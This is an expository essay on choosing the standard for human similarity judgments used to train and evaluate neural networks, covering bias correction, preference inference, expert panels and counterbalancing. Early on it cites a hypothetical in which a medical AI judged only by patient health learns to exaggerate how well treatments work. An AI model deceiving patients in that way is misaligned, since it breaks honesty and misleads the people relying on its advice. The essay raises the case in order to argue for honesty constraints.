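Usefulness can also conflict with truth. Suppose a network that helps people gather mushrooms places every white mushroom close to the deadly death cap. It is wrong about many harmless species, but it may keep more people alive than a more accurate network that occasionally mistakes a deadly mushroom for a harmless one. Kazeev and Phan raise a similar concern about AI advice. Patients who are too confident in a treatment are more likely to stick to it, so a system judged only by their health might learn to exaggerate how well treatments work. They would make honesty a constraint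 on how the system pursues good results. A team that judges similarity by purpose may likewise want to state which falsehoods it will not accept.

Of the three standards, the judges' own considered view overrules them the least, because it counts an answer as an error only if the judge would take it back on reflection. Nobody would tell people who compared habitats that they had answered the wrong question. This standard is suitable when the aim is to represent what people care about, but people can still be wrong after reflection.

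What people conclude on reflection can also depend on who is persuading them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions an experiment on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for the other side. Some philosophers instead imagine a judge with full information, but nobody can collect that judge's answers directly.

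### Why the answers alone can't identify the error

A team cannot avoid choosing a standard by analyzing the answers more carefully. The whale triplet shows why it is not enough to find the influence of body outline in the data and subtract it as a distortion.

Suppose again that attention to outline inflates only the whale–shark similarity, this time by an unknown amount $b$. Subtracting $b$ multiplies that pair's weight by $e^{-b}$, so the three pairs have shares in the proportion

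$$\text{whale–shark} : \text{whale–cow} : \text{shark–cow} = 6e^{-b} : 3 : 1$$

The result depends heavily on $b$:

| Assumed bias $b$ | Whale–shark | Whale–cow | Shark–cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 39% | 13% |
| 0.69 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 56% | 19% |

The whale belongs with the shark in the 0.5 row and with the cow in the 1.5 row, but every row fits the same 100 answers, because adding the assumed bias back to the corrected similarities always reproduces those answers. Asking more people would not help to choose between the rows.

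Researchers can't separate bias from error-free similarity using the judgments alone, whatever the dataset. Write $S = T + B$, where $S$ is the similarity that fits people's answers, $T$ is the similarity they would report without error, and $B$ is the bias. For any $T$, setting $B = S - T$ fits the answers equally well. Researchers can estimate the bias only if they first restrict what $T$ or $B$ could be.

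### Behavior, wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a more general result about machines that try to learn what people want by watching what they do. They describe a person with two parts. The reward function $R$ gives a score to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner $p$ turns those wants into behavior, and includes all of the person's biases and limitations. The machine sees only the resulting behavior, $\pi$, and looks for a planner and a reward function that would produce it:

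$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that makes this equation true. One such planner produces $\pi$ no matter what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would not help. A wrong guess can also lead to much worse results. Whatever the machine does, under some possible reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half as much as the worst possible choice could.

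Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Could the machine do the same? Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to produce the person's behavior, which sets a rough minimum length. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

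- The person wants nothing in particular and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and is perfectly irrational.

A believable explanation would probably take a longer program, because it would have to describe how strongly each bias affects each decision, including why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. This part is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. They also note that a program's length depends on the programming language, so their result requires a reasonable language.

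Another part of their argument does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse everything the person wants in the true explanation and make the planner reverse it back, the behavior stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The theorem applies to similarity judgments only by analogy. It concerns people who act to get what they want, and someone who picks the odd one out of three photographs may want only a small payment. The sum $S = T + B$ shows directly that the answers alone don't identify the bias, but it doesn't show whether simplicity would help.

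Across thousands of triplets, a statistician could find that people's answers are the sum of two simple patterns, one that follows ancestry and another that follows body outline. That would be a real discovery about how people judge similarity, but it wouldn't show which pattern is the judgment and which is the bias, because the sum is the same either way. A marine engineer could use the same analysis to treat ancestry as the bias and remove it.

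### Ways to restrict the choice

An outside label can determine the size of a correction as well as which pair should be most similar. By ancestry, the whale and the cow are equally distant from the shark, because their common ancestor lived long after the shark's line had split from theirs. The whale–shark and shark–cow similarities should therefore be equal, which requires $6e^{-b} = 1$, so $b = \ln 6$, or about 1.79. The corrected shares are then 20 percent for whale–shark, 60 percent for whale–cow and 20 percent for shark–cow.

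This calculation gives an exact answer because it assumes that ancestry is the right standard and that outline affects only the whale–shark pair, so the rest of the pattern needs no correction. We can't confirm either assumption from the clicks. The correction also makes the shark no more similar to the whale than to the cow, which removes information that could help a network recognize sea animals.

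A team can also ask about the same animals under different conditions. If people see the words "whale", "shark" and "cow" instead of photographs and no longer rate the whale as more similar to the shark than to the cow, then something in the photographs probably caused the earlier preference. Good experiments can measure some influences in this way, but whether an influence is an error is a separate question, since the team may want people to judge similarity by outline.

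Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may think he is bluffing and want his money, or she may love him and want to flatter him by losing. An observer could find out by watching her play a hand when she knows his cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because people already assume a great deal about how other people think.

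Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable and can't come from observation alone. People often agree about who is being irrational, so the two researchers infer that people share many of these assumptions. They hope to work out the rest from a few of them and enough data. In the whale example, the assumptions would be that ancestry is the standard for similarity and that outline makes one pair seem more similar than it is. Once the team writes these assumptions down, a critic can dispute either one.

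### Stated principles or observed behavior

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, arguing that developers should start from principles. They define alignment as adjusting a model toward a target, and call it empirical if the target is observed human behavior and prescriptive if the target comes from principles set in advance. Training on THINGS is empirical, and training on distances in an evolutionary tree would be prescriptive. A debiased target is a mixture, since it uses people's answers but relies on a principle to decide what to subtract.

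Rodemann and colleagues argue for principles mainly because larger samples do not remove bias and because people break rules they accept. Almost everyone agrees that if they prefer $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, they should prefer $x$ to $z$, but experiments show that people often choose otherwise, especially when there are many options. A model that copies their choices will also copy these inconsistencies. One remedy is to infer the preferences that follow from earlier answers instead of asking about them. If someone prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, the researcher records a preference for $x$ over $z$, so the final ranking cannot contradict itself.

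This is sensible if contradictions come from confusion. But similarity judgments may appear to contradict each other because people compared the items in different respects. Tversky's participants, taken as a group, judged Sweden to be more like Austria than Hungary was when the choices included one third country, but judged the reverse when they included another. They had compared political systems in one case and geography in the other, and a rule requiring the same order in both cases would erase that difference. A team should therefore find out why people break a rule before enforcing it.

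The experimental evidence for principles is also less clear than it seems. Rodemann and colleagues compare two methods a language model can use to choose each next word. The first scored higher on resemblance to human writing (87 to 83). The second scored higher on a measure based on two principles, that text should be coherent and should not repeat itself (90 to 82). Among human readers, 66% found the second method's text more coherent and 59% found it more fluent. Rodemann and colleagues take this as evidence that a principle can be a better guide than imitation. But human readers decided that the principle had worked, so observed judgments were still the final standard.

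It is unclear who should choose the principles, because different groups can want different ones without any of them being mistaken. Doctors might want a network to group tumors by the tissue they grow in, insurers by the cost of treatment, and patients by what it is like to live with them. Rodemann and colleagues point out that some rules of rational choice have broad support, but there is no such consensus about whether a tumor's treatment cost matters more than its origin.

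Kazeev and Phan would hold AI systems to a minimum standard that includes factual accuracy, and let people's values decide where no outside benchmark makes one side correct. By that test, a team may correct someone who pairs the whale with the shark because they think both are fish, but not someone who knows the facts and is comparing habitats. The test does not settle which features people should compare.

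They admit that their minimum standard comes from a particular tradition, but defend it on the grounds that a factual claim can be checked against reality in a way that a preference can't. Even so, personal taste can easily influence such a standard. Kazeev and Phan say that AI systems should adapt to arbitrary local conventions such as date formats, but make an exception, presumably as a joke, for imperial units, which they call an offense against science.

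Even when developers use raw judgments, someone still chooses whose judgments count. Kazeev and Phan observe that a system meant to follow people's average preferences actually follows those of the people its developers paid to answer. They suggest publishing the principles and the reasons for them, recording changes, and letting the people affected object. These steps don't guarantee a good choice, but they let outsiders see that someone made one.

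### The question has to match the standard

A team can choose a good standard and still collect answers to a different question. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Judging facts, judging norms*, using rules such as a ban on aggressive dogs in an apartment building. They asked one group factual questions, such as whether the dog in a photograph looked aggressive. A second group read the rule and judged whether the dog violated it. The factual answers implied more violations than the second group found, even though a dog that looks aggressive would seem to break the rule.

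The difference carried over to the models. Models trained on factual answers made significantly different judgments from those trained on judgments about the rule, and tended to be harsher. In some cases the kind of judgment used for training affected performance more than factors that usually get more attention, such as the amount of training data. People seem to apply a rule with some leniency, which is lost when a researcher asks them only for the facts.

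The same thing could easily happen with triplets, although these experiments were not about similarity. Someone might answer "whale and cow" when asked which two animals are most closely related, but "whale and shark" when asked which two the museum should display together. These answers are consistent because the first question is about a fact and the second is about a decision. A team organizing a display should not assume that judgments about ancestry will show which animals to group together.

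### Writing the standard down

It is tempting to settle on a standard after seeing the answers, because almost any pattern can then look like a bias. A short written statement before data collection makes this harder. It should cover the following:

1. **The purpose and the respect.** Say what the network is for and in what way items should count as similar. If the network will serve several purposes, say which one wins when they conflict.
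2. **What settles a disagreement.** Name the evolutionary tree, the laboratory test, the task or the procedure for reflection that will decide whether an answer is wrong. Say who chose it and who can change it.
3. **Where the standard does not apply.** Ancestry can't decide between a whale, a chair and a cup. Say whether such triplets keep their raw answers or drop out of the data.
4. **The exact question.** Write the words that judges will see. If the standard concerns facts but the network will make decisions, ask a small group each version and compare their answers.
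5. **The assumed bias.** Say which pairs it affects, in which direction, and how the team will estimate its size. Then work out how large it must be to change the verdict. If the estimate in the whale example is 0.8, give or take 0.3, it falls on both sides of 0.69, and the team should not claim to know which pair is correct.
6. **What the correction must not damage.** List the tasks on which the network should still do as well as one trained on raw judgments, and the largest loss the team would accept.

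A museum that wants visitors to find related animals might write that two animals are more similar the more recently their lineages split, and that its zoologists will settle disputes using a published evolutionary tree. Judges would be asked, "Which two of these animals are most closely related?" Triplets that contain anything other than animals would keep their raw answers. If the corrected network became more than one percentage point worse at recognizing animals from a single photograph, the museum would use the raw judgments instead.

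## Using experts as the judges

The museum could ask its zoologists to judge all the triplets, not just the disputed ones. They know facts that most visitors don't, and they have practice deciding which facts matter. But there are few of them, their time is expensive, and they won't always agree. They also organize what they know around their own work, which may differ from the work the network is for.

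### What expertise changes

The best-known evidence on how experts judge similarity comes from physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and when they sorted the problems again, they made nearly the same piles as before.

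The undergraduates mostly put problems in the same pile when they contained the same objects, such as rotating disks or blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students grouped problems that follow from the same law, such as conservation of energy, even when the objects had nothing in common. Everyone had the same instructions, so the undergraduates knew what kind of similarity to look for but still sorted by surface features. Asking ordinary people a more precise question may therefore not change their answers.

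Expertise also comes in degrees. For a second experiment, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 physics problems, using the same objects in problems that involved different laws. One undergraduate classified two momentum problems as energy problems because their wording mentioned energy. A fourth-year physics student grouped the problems by law, but then divided each group by the objects in the problems. A graduate student sorted by law but disagreed with the researchers about which law applied to four problems, and a physics professor disagreed about one.

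Other researchers have often failed to replicate the original result, because the difference between experts and novices depends heavily on the choice of problems. A surprisingly small set of carefully chosen problems can tell the two groups apart. The choice of triplets probably matters in the same way. Zoologists and visitors who see a whale, a shark and a chair will both reject the chair, so a team that draws triplets at random may pay experts for answers that anyone could give. It would make more sense to show experts the triplets in which surface resemblance and the chosen standard conflict, and use ordinary judgments for the rest.

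*Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* (Devantier, Minda and colleagues, 2009) tested ten conflicts of this kind. Each triplet described a patient with diabetes and two possible matches. In one triplet, the surface match was another older woman who had had diabetes for about as long. The deep match had less in common with the first patient, but neither could safely inject insulin at home, because one was blind and the other had arthritis.

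The 11 endocrinologists who finished the task chose the deep match 56% of the time, compared with 51% for eight medical residents and 30% for 15 medical students. The samples are small, and the results varied a lot between triplets. The students' share of deep matches ranged from zero on one triplet to 87% on another.

The endocrinologists clearly differed from the students, but 56% is not much above chance. On five of the ten triplets, most of the endocrinologists preferred the surface match. Training on their majority answers would therefore mean using a target that follows surface features half the time, even though every judge was a specialist.

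The question is probably part of the reason. Devantier and colleagues asked which patient best formed a group with the first, and told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, so an endocrinologist who matched two patients by age and sex had not made a mistake. But Chi's PhD students knew they should compare solutions. Experts can see the deeper similarity, but they may not use it unless asked.

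Surface resemblance still affects experts somewhat, even when the question is clear. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989), in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked people to decide whether two mechanics problems would be solved in similar ways. Experts relied mainly on the underlying principles, but did clearly worse when surface features were similar. If zoologists are like physicists, they will pair the whale with the shark less often than visitors do, but still slightly too often. Expert judgments used as a training target may therefore need some debiasing too.

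### Experts in what?

In 1997, Douglas Medin and three colleagues asked several kinds of tree expert to sort trees into groups. According to a summary by Devantier and colleagues, taxonomists tended to group trees by their evolutionary relationships, while landscape architects and maintenance workers used practical categories such as weed trees and ornamental trees. A network trained on the taxonomists' judgments might help a botanist predict which species share a disease, but it would be a poor guide for choosing what to plant beside a patio.

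Solomon, Medin and Lynch (1999) explain in *Concepts Do More Than Categorize* that the landscapers who sorted trees into practical groups still relied on taxonomy to decide whether a biological property of one kind of tree would hold for another. They suspect that the landscapers would have returned to their practical groups for a practical question, such as whether a red oak would shade a house as well as a sugar maple. So a team that can't find the ideal kind of expert may be able to get the judgments it needs by asking the experts it has for predictions instead of similarity judgments.

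Experts may also disagree with novices about which items are typical. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate how good an example of a tree each of 48 trees was, and found that the category was structured differently for the two groups. Training on expert judgments could therefore change which items lie near the center of a category, as well as which categories there are.

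People's jobs affect what they find similar, possibly because they learn to rely on the features that matter for their work. Solomon and colleagues describe an experiment in which people diagnosed invented diseases and then chose treatments that depended on only some of the symptoms. Afterwards, they diagnosed more accurately from the symptoms that had mattered for treatment than from the others. Doctors who treat a disease and scientists who study its causes could come to judge similarity differently for the same reason. This is a good reason to choose judges who do the job the network will support, even if other people know more about the subject in general.

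### Getting enough judgments from a few people

THINGS collected millions of answers from online workers, but no team is likely to get that many from specialists. Three teams that published expert judgments in 2026 dealt with this differently.

The simplest way to use experts as judges is to collect only a few hundred triplets. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist judged 300 triplets of chest X-rays, choosing which of two images was clinically more similar to a reference image. A second radiologist judged 100 of the same triplets.

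In *Assessing Multimodal Chronic Wound Embeddings with Expert Triplet Agreement*, Kabus, Hindel and colleagues (2026) collected 513 triplets from one dermatologist, using 53 photographs of wounds from patients with a rare genetic disease that makes the skin extremely fragile. Each triplet compares two photographs with a third, the reference. The 53 photographs allow 70,278 such triplets, so the dermatologist judged fewer than 1% of them.

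It is also possible to get many comparisons from a single task. In the Stakeholder Grounding Exercise, which Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, an expert arranges 20 short statements on a flat canvas, with similar statements close together. The distances then show which of any two statements is closer to a third. One arrangement yields

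$$20 \times \binom{19}{2} = 20 \times 171 = 3{,}420$$

comparisons. In a half-day workshop, six experts each arranged 14 sets of statements about Danish policy problems. Another six arranged seven sets each, online, about how US government agencies use AI.

These comparisons contain less information than the same number of independent comparisons would, because they all come from the positions of 20 statements. A flat canvas also can't show every pattern of similarity. For example, four statements can't all be the same distance from each other, so an expert who finds them equally similar has to put some pairs farther apart than others. Rystrøm and colleagues reduced this problem by giving less attention to near ties. For each comparison, they divided the larger distance by the smaller one and looked at how agreement changed as they raised the minimum ratio. When both experts had placed one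 statement at least about three times as far away as the other, the experts agreed about 90% of the time.

Kabus and colleagues also used a language model as a synthetic expert. They told gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI, to act as a specialist in the disease. For each question, they gave it written descriptions of three wounds and asked which of two was more similar to the third. It answered 68,913 questions, about 98% of those possible. The team gave each wound four adjustable numbers and fitted them to the answers with the same kind of loss used for NIGHTS, but without the margin of 0.05.

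The fitted representation agreed with the real dermatologist 67.4% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the best existing text representation. With only 1% of the synthetic answers, agreement fell to 62.6%. A smaller version of the same language model achieved 61.7%, and MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, achieved 61.1%. Kabus and colleagues conclude that general reasoning matters more here than medical training. But MedGemma is much smaller than gpt-oss-120b and did about as well as the general model closest to it in size, so size may explain the difference.

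A synthetic expert still depends on a real one. The language model worked only from descriptions of the wounds by a dermatologist, who had already decided that depth, inflammation and the shape of the border were worth mentioning. If the model is wrong about wounds, it will probably repeat the mistake across thousands of answers. The 513 human answers make the method credible because they allow the synthetic expert to be checked against someone who treats patients.

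### How far existing networks are from experts

None of the 18 publicly available image networks that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested matched the radiologist's choices better than chance. Their scores ranged from 42.7% to 51.3%, and guessing would average 50%. Seven networks that the team had trained to recognize medical findings did no better. Looking only at the 77 triplets in which just one of the two candidates shared a finding with the reference did not help either.

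The networks' representations do contain information about disease, but it seems to have little influence on the distances. Simple classifiers trained on the representations of the 18 networks could detect 14 kinds of finding fairly well. Given one X-ray with a finding and one without, they gave the higher score to the one with the finding between 73% and 79% of the time, depending on the network. The representations also contain a lot that a radiologist would ignore. On one collection, a classifier could tell with 86% accuracy which of 15 manufacturers had made the scanner.

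That is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on expert judgments. A map like the one AligNet's teacher uses can change how much each feature counts without teaching the network anything new. A few hundred or a few thousand expert answers might be enough to fit a restrained map of this kind. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used their radiologists only to test networks, so they did not try this.

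Rystrøm and colleagues report a smaller gap for text. They measured agreement with a score called alpha, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. If two judges agree on a share $P$ of the comparisons, then

$$\alpha = 2P - 1$$

The best of 32 text models scored 18.2 points below the experts' agreement with each other on statements about welfare, 26.9 points below on responsible AI, and 16.1 points below on government uses of AI. The score doubles differences in agreement, so the gaps in agreement rates are half as large. On responsible AI, two experts agreed about 82% of the time, and the best model agreed with an expert about 69% of the time. Even this may slightly exaggerate the gap, because the team compared two experts only on cases both had placed clearly, but compared a model with an expert on any case the expert had placed clearly.

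The models' mistakes resemble those of Chi's undergraduates. Experts placed a complaint about complicated central regulation near a statement that revising the Budget Law takes too long, because both describe the same obstacle for local government. The best model placed the regulation complaint closer to a statement about inequality and polarization. It also grouped together statements that mention harms from AI, although the experts distinguished deliberate manipulation from biased systems and from the difficulty of checking facts.

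A fixed representation can do better than this. Rystrøm and colleagues combined all the experts' arrangements into a single set of positions, which matched the individual experts 14 to 30 points better than the best model did. The comparison favors these positions because the team tested them on the same arrangements it built them from, but it still shows that much of what the experts see does not depend on which other statements are on the canvas.

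For wounds, Kabus and colleagues reached 71.6% agreement with the dermatologist using images alone and 73.5% using images and text, compared with 67.9% for the best existing network. With 513 triplets, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the benefit of adding text could be due to chance. Asking the dermatologist which wounds looked most alike was also an odd choice, because the team hopes to help doctors find similar cases and learn how treatment turned out, and two wounds that look the same may heal very differently.

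None of these teams trained a network on experts' own similarity judgments and then tested whether it learned new tasks more easily. Kabus and colleagues came closest, but they trained on synthetic judgments and measured success by agreement with the dermatologist. All three teams show that networks differ from experts. That is a reason to try training on expert judgments, but it isn't evidence that doing so would preserve the gains from training on ordinary human judgments.

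### How many experts, and what to do when they disagree

The two radiologists chose the same X-ray in 73 of the 100 triplets that both judged. They agreed about as often on the more factual question of whether a named finding was present in an image, giving the same answer for 111 of 150 images (74%). So their disagreement about similarity doesn't necessarily mean that questions about similarity are vague or subjective.

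How many radiologists would it take to get a reliable answer? Suppose that every triplet has one answer that radiologists lean towards, and that each radiologist independently gives this answer with probability $p$. Two of them agree if both give it or if both miss it, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx 0.84$$

The majority of three radiologists would then give the favored answer with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, or about 93%, and the majority of five would give it with probability of about 97%, so a panel of three to five would remove most of the noise.

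But the 73% agreement could also have another explanation. Perhaps the answer is obvious to every radiologist in 46% of the triplets, and in the other 54% each radiologist is equally likely to choose either image. Two radiologists would then agree on all of the first group and, on average, half of the second, which again makes 73%. Hiring more radiologists would not help with the second group, because neither image is favored. A majority vote would still record a clear winner for those triplets, whereas a soft target would stay close to 50–50.

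To tell these cases apart, a team needs several experts to judge the same triplets, and each expert to judge some of them twice, as some THINGS workers did. If experts repeat their own answers but disagree with each other, they may be using different criteria. One radiologist might compare hearts and another lungs. The team should then specify in its written standard which comparison it wants, or train a separate representation for each. Experts can also discuss disputed cases until they agree, as specialists have done for eye-disease labels.

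Only one dermatologist judged the wound triplets, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. If $p$ were 0.84 for wounds too, the noise ceiling would be 84%, and the model's 73.5% would leave room for improvement. If dermatologists find these wounds harder to compare than radiologists find X-rays, the model may already be near the ceiling.

It takes fewer experts to compare existing models than to train a new one. Rystrøm and colleagues ranked their 32 models again using every possible panel of two, three, four or five of their six Danish experts, and the rankings hardly changed. But all the panels drew on the same six people, five of whom worked at one think tank. Experts from six different organizations might have agreed less, because people who work together may learn to see things alike. Solomon and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had built a Lego model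 with a partner later sorted the pieces more similarly than people who had built it alone.

Rystrøm and colleagues deliberately chose similar people to capture how one professional community interprets the statements. They thought a more varied panel would dilute this. Their choice is reasonable if the same community will use the network. Otherwise, high agreement among colleagues can be mistaken for knowledge when it reflects a local habit.

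### Checking that the experts are experts

Most teams identify experts by their job or degree. Devantier and colleagues accepted any practicing endocrinologist. The panel for government uses of AI was six PhD students working on AI and society. These people surely knew more than the general public, but nobody tested how much more, or whether they knew what mattered for the judgments.

Experience is an imperfect substitute for a test. Across all participants in the diabetes experiment, those with more years of experience chose more deep matches on triplets about diagnosis, but not on triplets about managing the disease, where the residents already did as well as the specialists. Hardiman and colleagues found large differences even among novices with the same amount of experience. Those who relied more on principles solved problems better and sorted them more like experts.

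A test of knowledge is therefore more informative than a job title. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) developed one for the philosophy of free will in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*. A museum could similarly ask candidates how long ago various lineages split and score the answers against a published evolutionary tree. The questions should have answers that anyone can look up. If the museum instead hired the people whose similarity judgments it liked best, their agreement with its view would prove nothing.

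### Biases that experts keep

Knowing a subject doesn't seem to protect people from more general biases. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 other academics. They used versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle by causing the death of one. In one version, the person flips a switch that diverts the vehicle towards the victim, and in another, they push the victim into its path.

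Participants rated how good or bad each action was. Giving both actions the same rating treats them as morally alike, so it is close to a similarity judgment. The two actions got the same rating from 24% of participants who saw the switch first, compared with 45% of those who saw the push first. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. The effect was larger among philosophers who specialized in ethics, but the difference could be due to chance.

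Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky response when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32% did when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these effects were no less susceptible. Making people wait 15 seconds and asking them to consider other ways of describing the case didn't help either. Later studies have confirmed the finding about order, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

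Experts' personalities may also affect their judgments. Schulz and colleagues found that extraversion predicted bias in expert judgments about free will. A small panel could easily contain too many extraverts, and a knowledge test would not reveal this.

These results come from moral judgments, and philosophers rarely find out whether a moral judgment was right. Dermatologists sometimes get biopsy results, which may help them correct some errors. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might work better than reflection. But doctors may still be prone to the same errors, so a team should take the same precautions with experts as with anyone else, such as randomizing the order of cases.

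### Whose similarity?

*Aligned Machine* makes the more basic objection that small expert panels have become a substitute for human understanding in general, so benchmarks overrepresent how experts see things and hide how other people interpret meaning. It therefore opened its own benchmark to the public, recruiting 115 volunteers through social media. Each volunteer was shown 25 comparisons between two pairs of words or pictures and asked which pair was more similar.

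The volunteers barely agreed with each other. On the 161 comparisons each judged by exactly two people, the two gave the same answer about 53% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.056, compared with 0.459 for the two radiologists. *Aligned Machine* interprets this disagreement as a sign of real diversity in how people understand similarity. It may be, but the pairs came from shuffling words at random, so many of the questions may not have had a clear answer. The volunteers also never saw the same question twice, and the paper acknowledges that it can't separate differences between people from individual inconsistency.

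Expert and public judgments are useful for different things. Rystrøm and colleagues warn against treating their panels' views as human judgment in general, and recommend their exercise for checking whether a model suits a particular group of users. A search engine for the public has to reflect what the public means by its queries, but a hospital that wants to find comparable X-rays has no reason to ask volunteers from social media. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who presents expert judgments as the human view, but it doesn't apply to the hospital's use of experts.

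Deciding whether to use experts as judges is harder when they have to interpret what other people say. Local politicians wrote the statements about welfare, and the panel decided which of them were alike. Rystrøm and colleagues checked whether the panel agreed less about statements from some groups of politicians than from others, and found only small differences. But panel members can agree and still misunderstand a politician. It would be worth asking some of the politicians to arrange their own statements.

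### When non-experts are enough

Some tasks seem to require an expert but don't. For *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023), Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues had two people with no medical background mark the tubes visible in chest X-rays. The tubes matter because a network can learn to recognize a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. The two annotators labelled 3,709 images for chest drains, and the team kept the 3,543 on which both were certain.

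A network trained on these labels detected drains about as well when judged against a radiologist's labels as against the annotators' own. It scored 92.1 against the annotators' labels, and 92.6 and 89.6 against two sets of the radiologist's labels, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. In another collection, the annotators' agreement with the existing labels varied by type of tube. Kappa was 0.91 for tubes inserted into the windpipe through the neck and 0.72 for chest drains, but only moderate for feeding tubes and breathing tubes.

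The two annotators had read medical guides and worked hard at the task, so hurried online workers might do worse. Cheplygina and colleagues also insist that non-expert labels are suitable only for training, and that reliable evaluation still needs experts. The wound study similarly used the language model's answers for fitting and the dermatologist's for testing.

A team can cheaply test whether it needs experts by giving the same few hundred triplets to experts and ordinary judges. If the ordinary judges agree with the experts about as often as the experts agree with each other, the ordinary judges can do the rest. If not, they may still be able to do part of the job. Cheplygina and colleagues mention a study of skin lesions in which non-experts marked visible features such as asymmetry, and a network that learned these features alongside the diagnosis became more accurate. Visitors to the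 museum could likewise mark which animals have gills or fur, and the zoologists could decide what those features indicate about ancestry.

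## Removing known biases from ordinary people's judgments

A museum that wants to show how its visitors see animals has good reason to collect judgments from visitors rather than zoologists. If it knows that visitors' answers are biased in a particular way, such as favoring whichever picture comes first, it can remove only that bias. The result is called a debiased target. The museum can make the correction when it designs the questions, models the people who answered them, or decides which answers to keep, or after it has fitted a representation. Early corrections usually need fewer assumptions, because the museum can still change what people see.

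### Balancing the order

Suppose people see a reference picture and choose which of two others, A or B, is more similar to it. A random half of them see A first and the rest see B first. Researchers call this counterbalancing. People choose A 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The corrected share for A is the average, 60%.

The same answers also show how large the order effect is. Let $T$ be how much more similar A is to the reference than B is, on the scale the softmax uses, and let $b$ be the advantage of coming first. Then

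$$T + b = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85 \qquad T - b = \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} = 0$$

Both $T$ and $b$ are therefore about 0.42, and a $T$ of 0.42 again gives A a share of about 60%.

The museum can solve for both unknowns because it has two equations, the second of which it got by moving a picture without changing the animal in it. It can't do the same with shape, because it can't show visitors a whale without a whale's outline. The whale triplet therefore gives only one equation, $T + b = 0.69$, where $b$ is now the effect of body outline. Replacing the photographs with words would remove the outline, but it could also change $T$.

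Counterbalancing gives the true share only if coming first helps A and B equally. A's true share is 50% if coming first helps only A, and 70% if it helps only B. A team can check this assumption by estimating the order effect separately for different pairs of pictures. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the team should report a range instead of a single corrected share.

Sometimes a team can measure a bias overall but not for any particular comparison. In *Bird song comparison using deep learning trained from avian perceptual judgments*, Zandberg, Morfi and colleagues (2024) taught zebra finches to hop to one perch for one group of sounds and to another for a second group. They played new sounds and recorded which perch each bird chose. The birds chose one side about 64% of the time. The team could adjust for this average preference. But because they used each set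 of sounds with only one bird and never swapped the sides, they couldn't tell how much the preference had affected a given choice.

Counterbalancing also discards any real effect of order. As Born and colleagues recount, Amos Tversky argued in 1977 against treating similarity as a distance, partly because people's judgments are asymmetric. For example, people might more readily say that a pony is like a horse than that a horse is like a pony. Averaging the two directions loses this difference. Ordinary training would remove it anyway, whether or not the team considers it a bias, because the dot product of two representations and the distance between them are the same in either order.

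### Is an effect of context an error?

The same design works for context. The museum can show the whale and the shark with many different third animals and average over them, as THINGS does by drawing its triplets at random. It's less clear, though, that the museum should average out the effects of context.

In *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026) collected similarity judgments of medical pathology images and household items, varying the context in which people gave them. Vision models trained on judgments from different contexts differed widely in performance. The team also concluded that performance alone may be a poor measure of how closely a model's representation matches people's.

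Born and colleagues treat context as information. Their model computes the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ as

$$s_{ij|c} = x_i^\top A_c\, x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two representations and $A_c$ is a grid of numbers that depends on the context image. A deer in view can therefore increase the weight of features that animals share. Across six networks, this model predicted people's choices about 8 to 9 percentage points more accurately than a version that ignored context.

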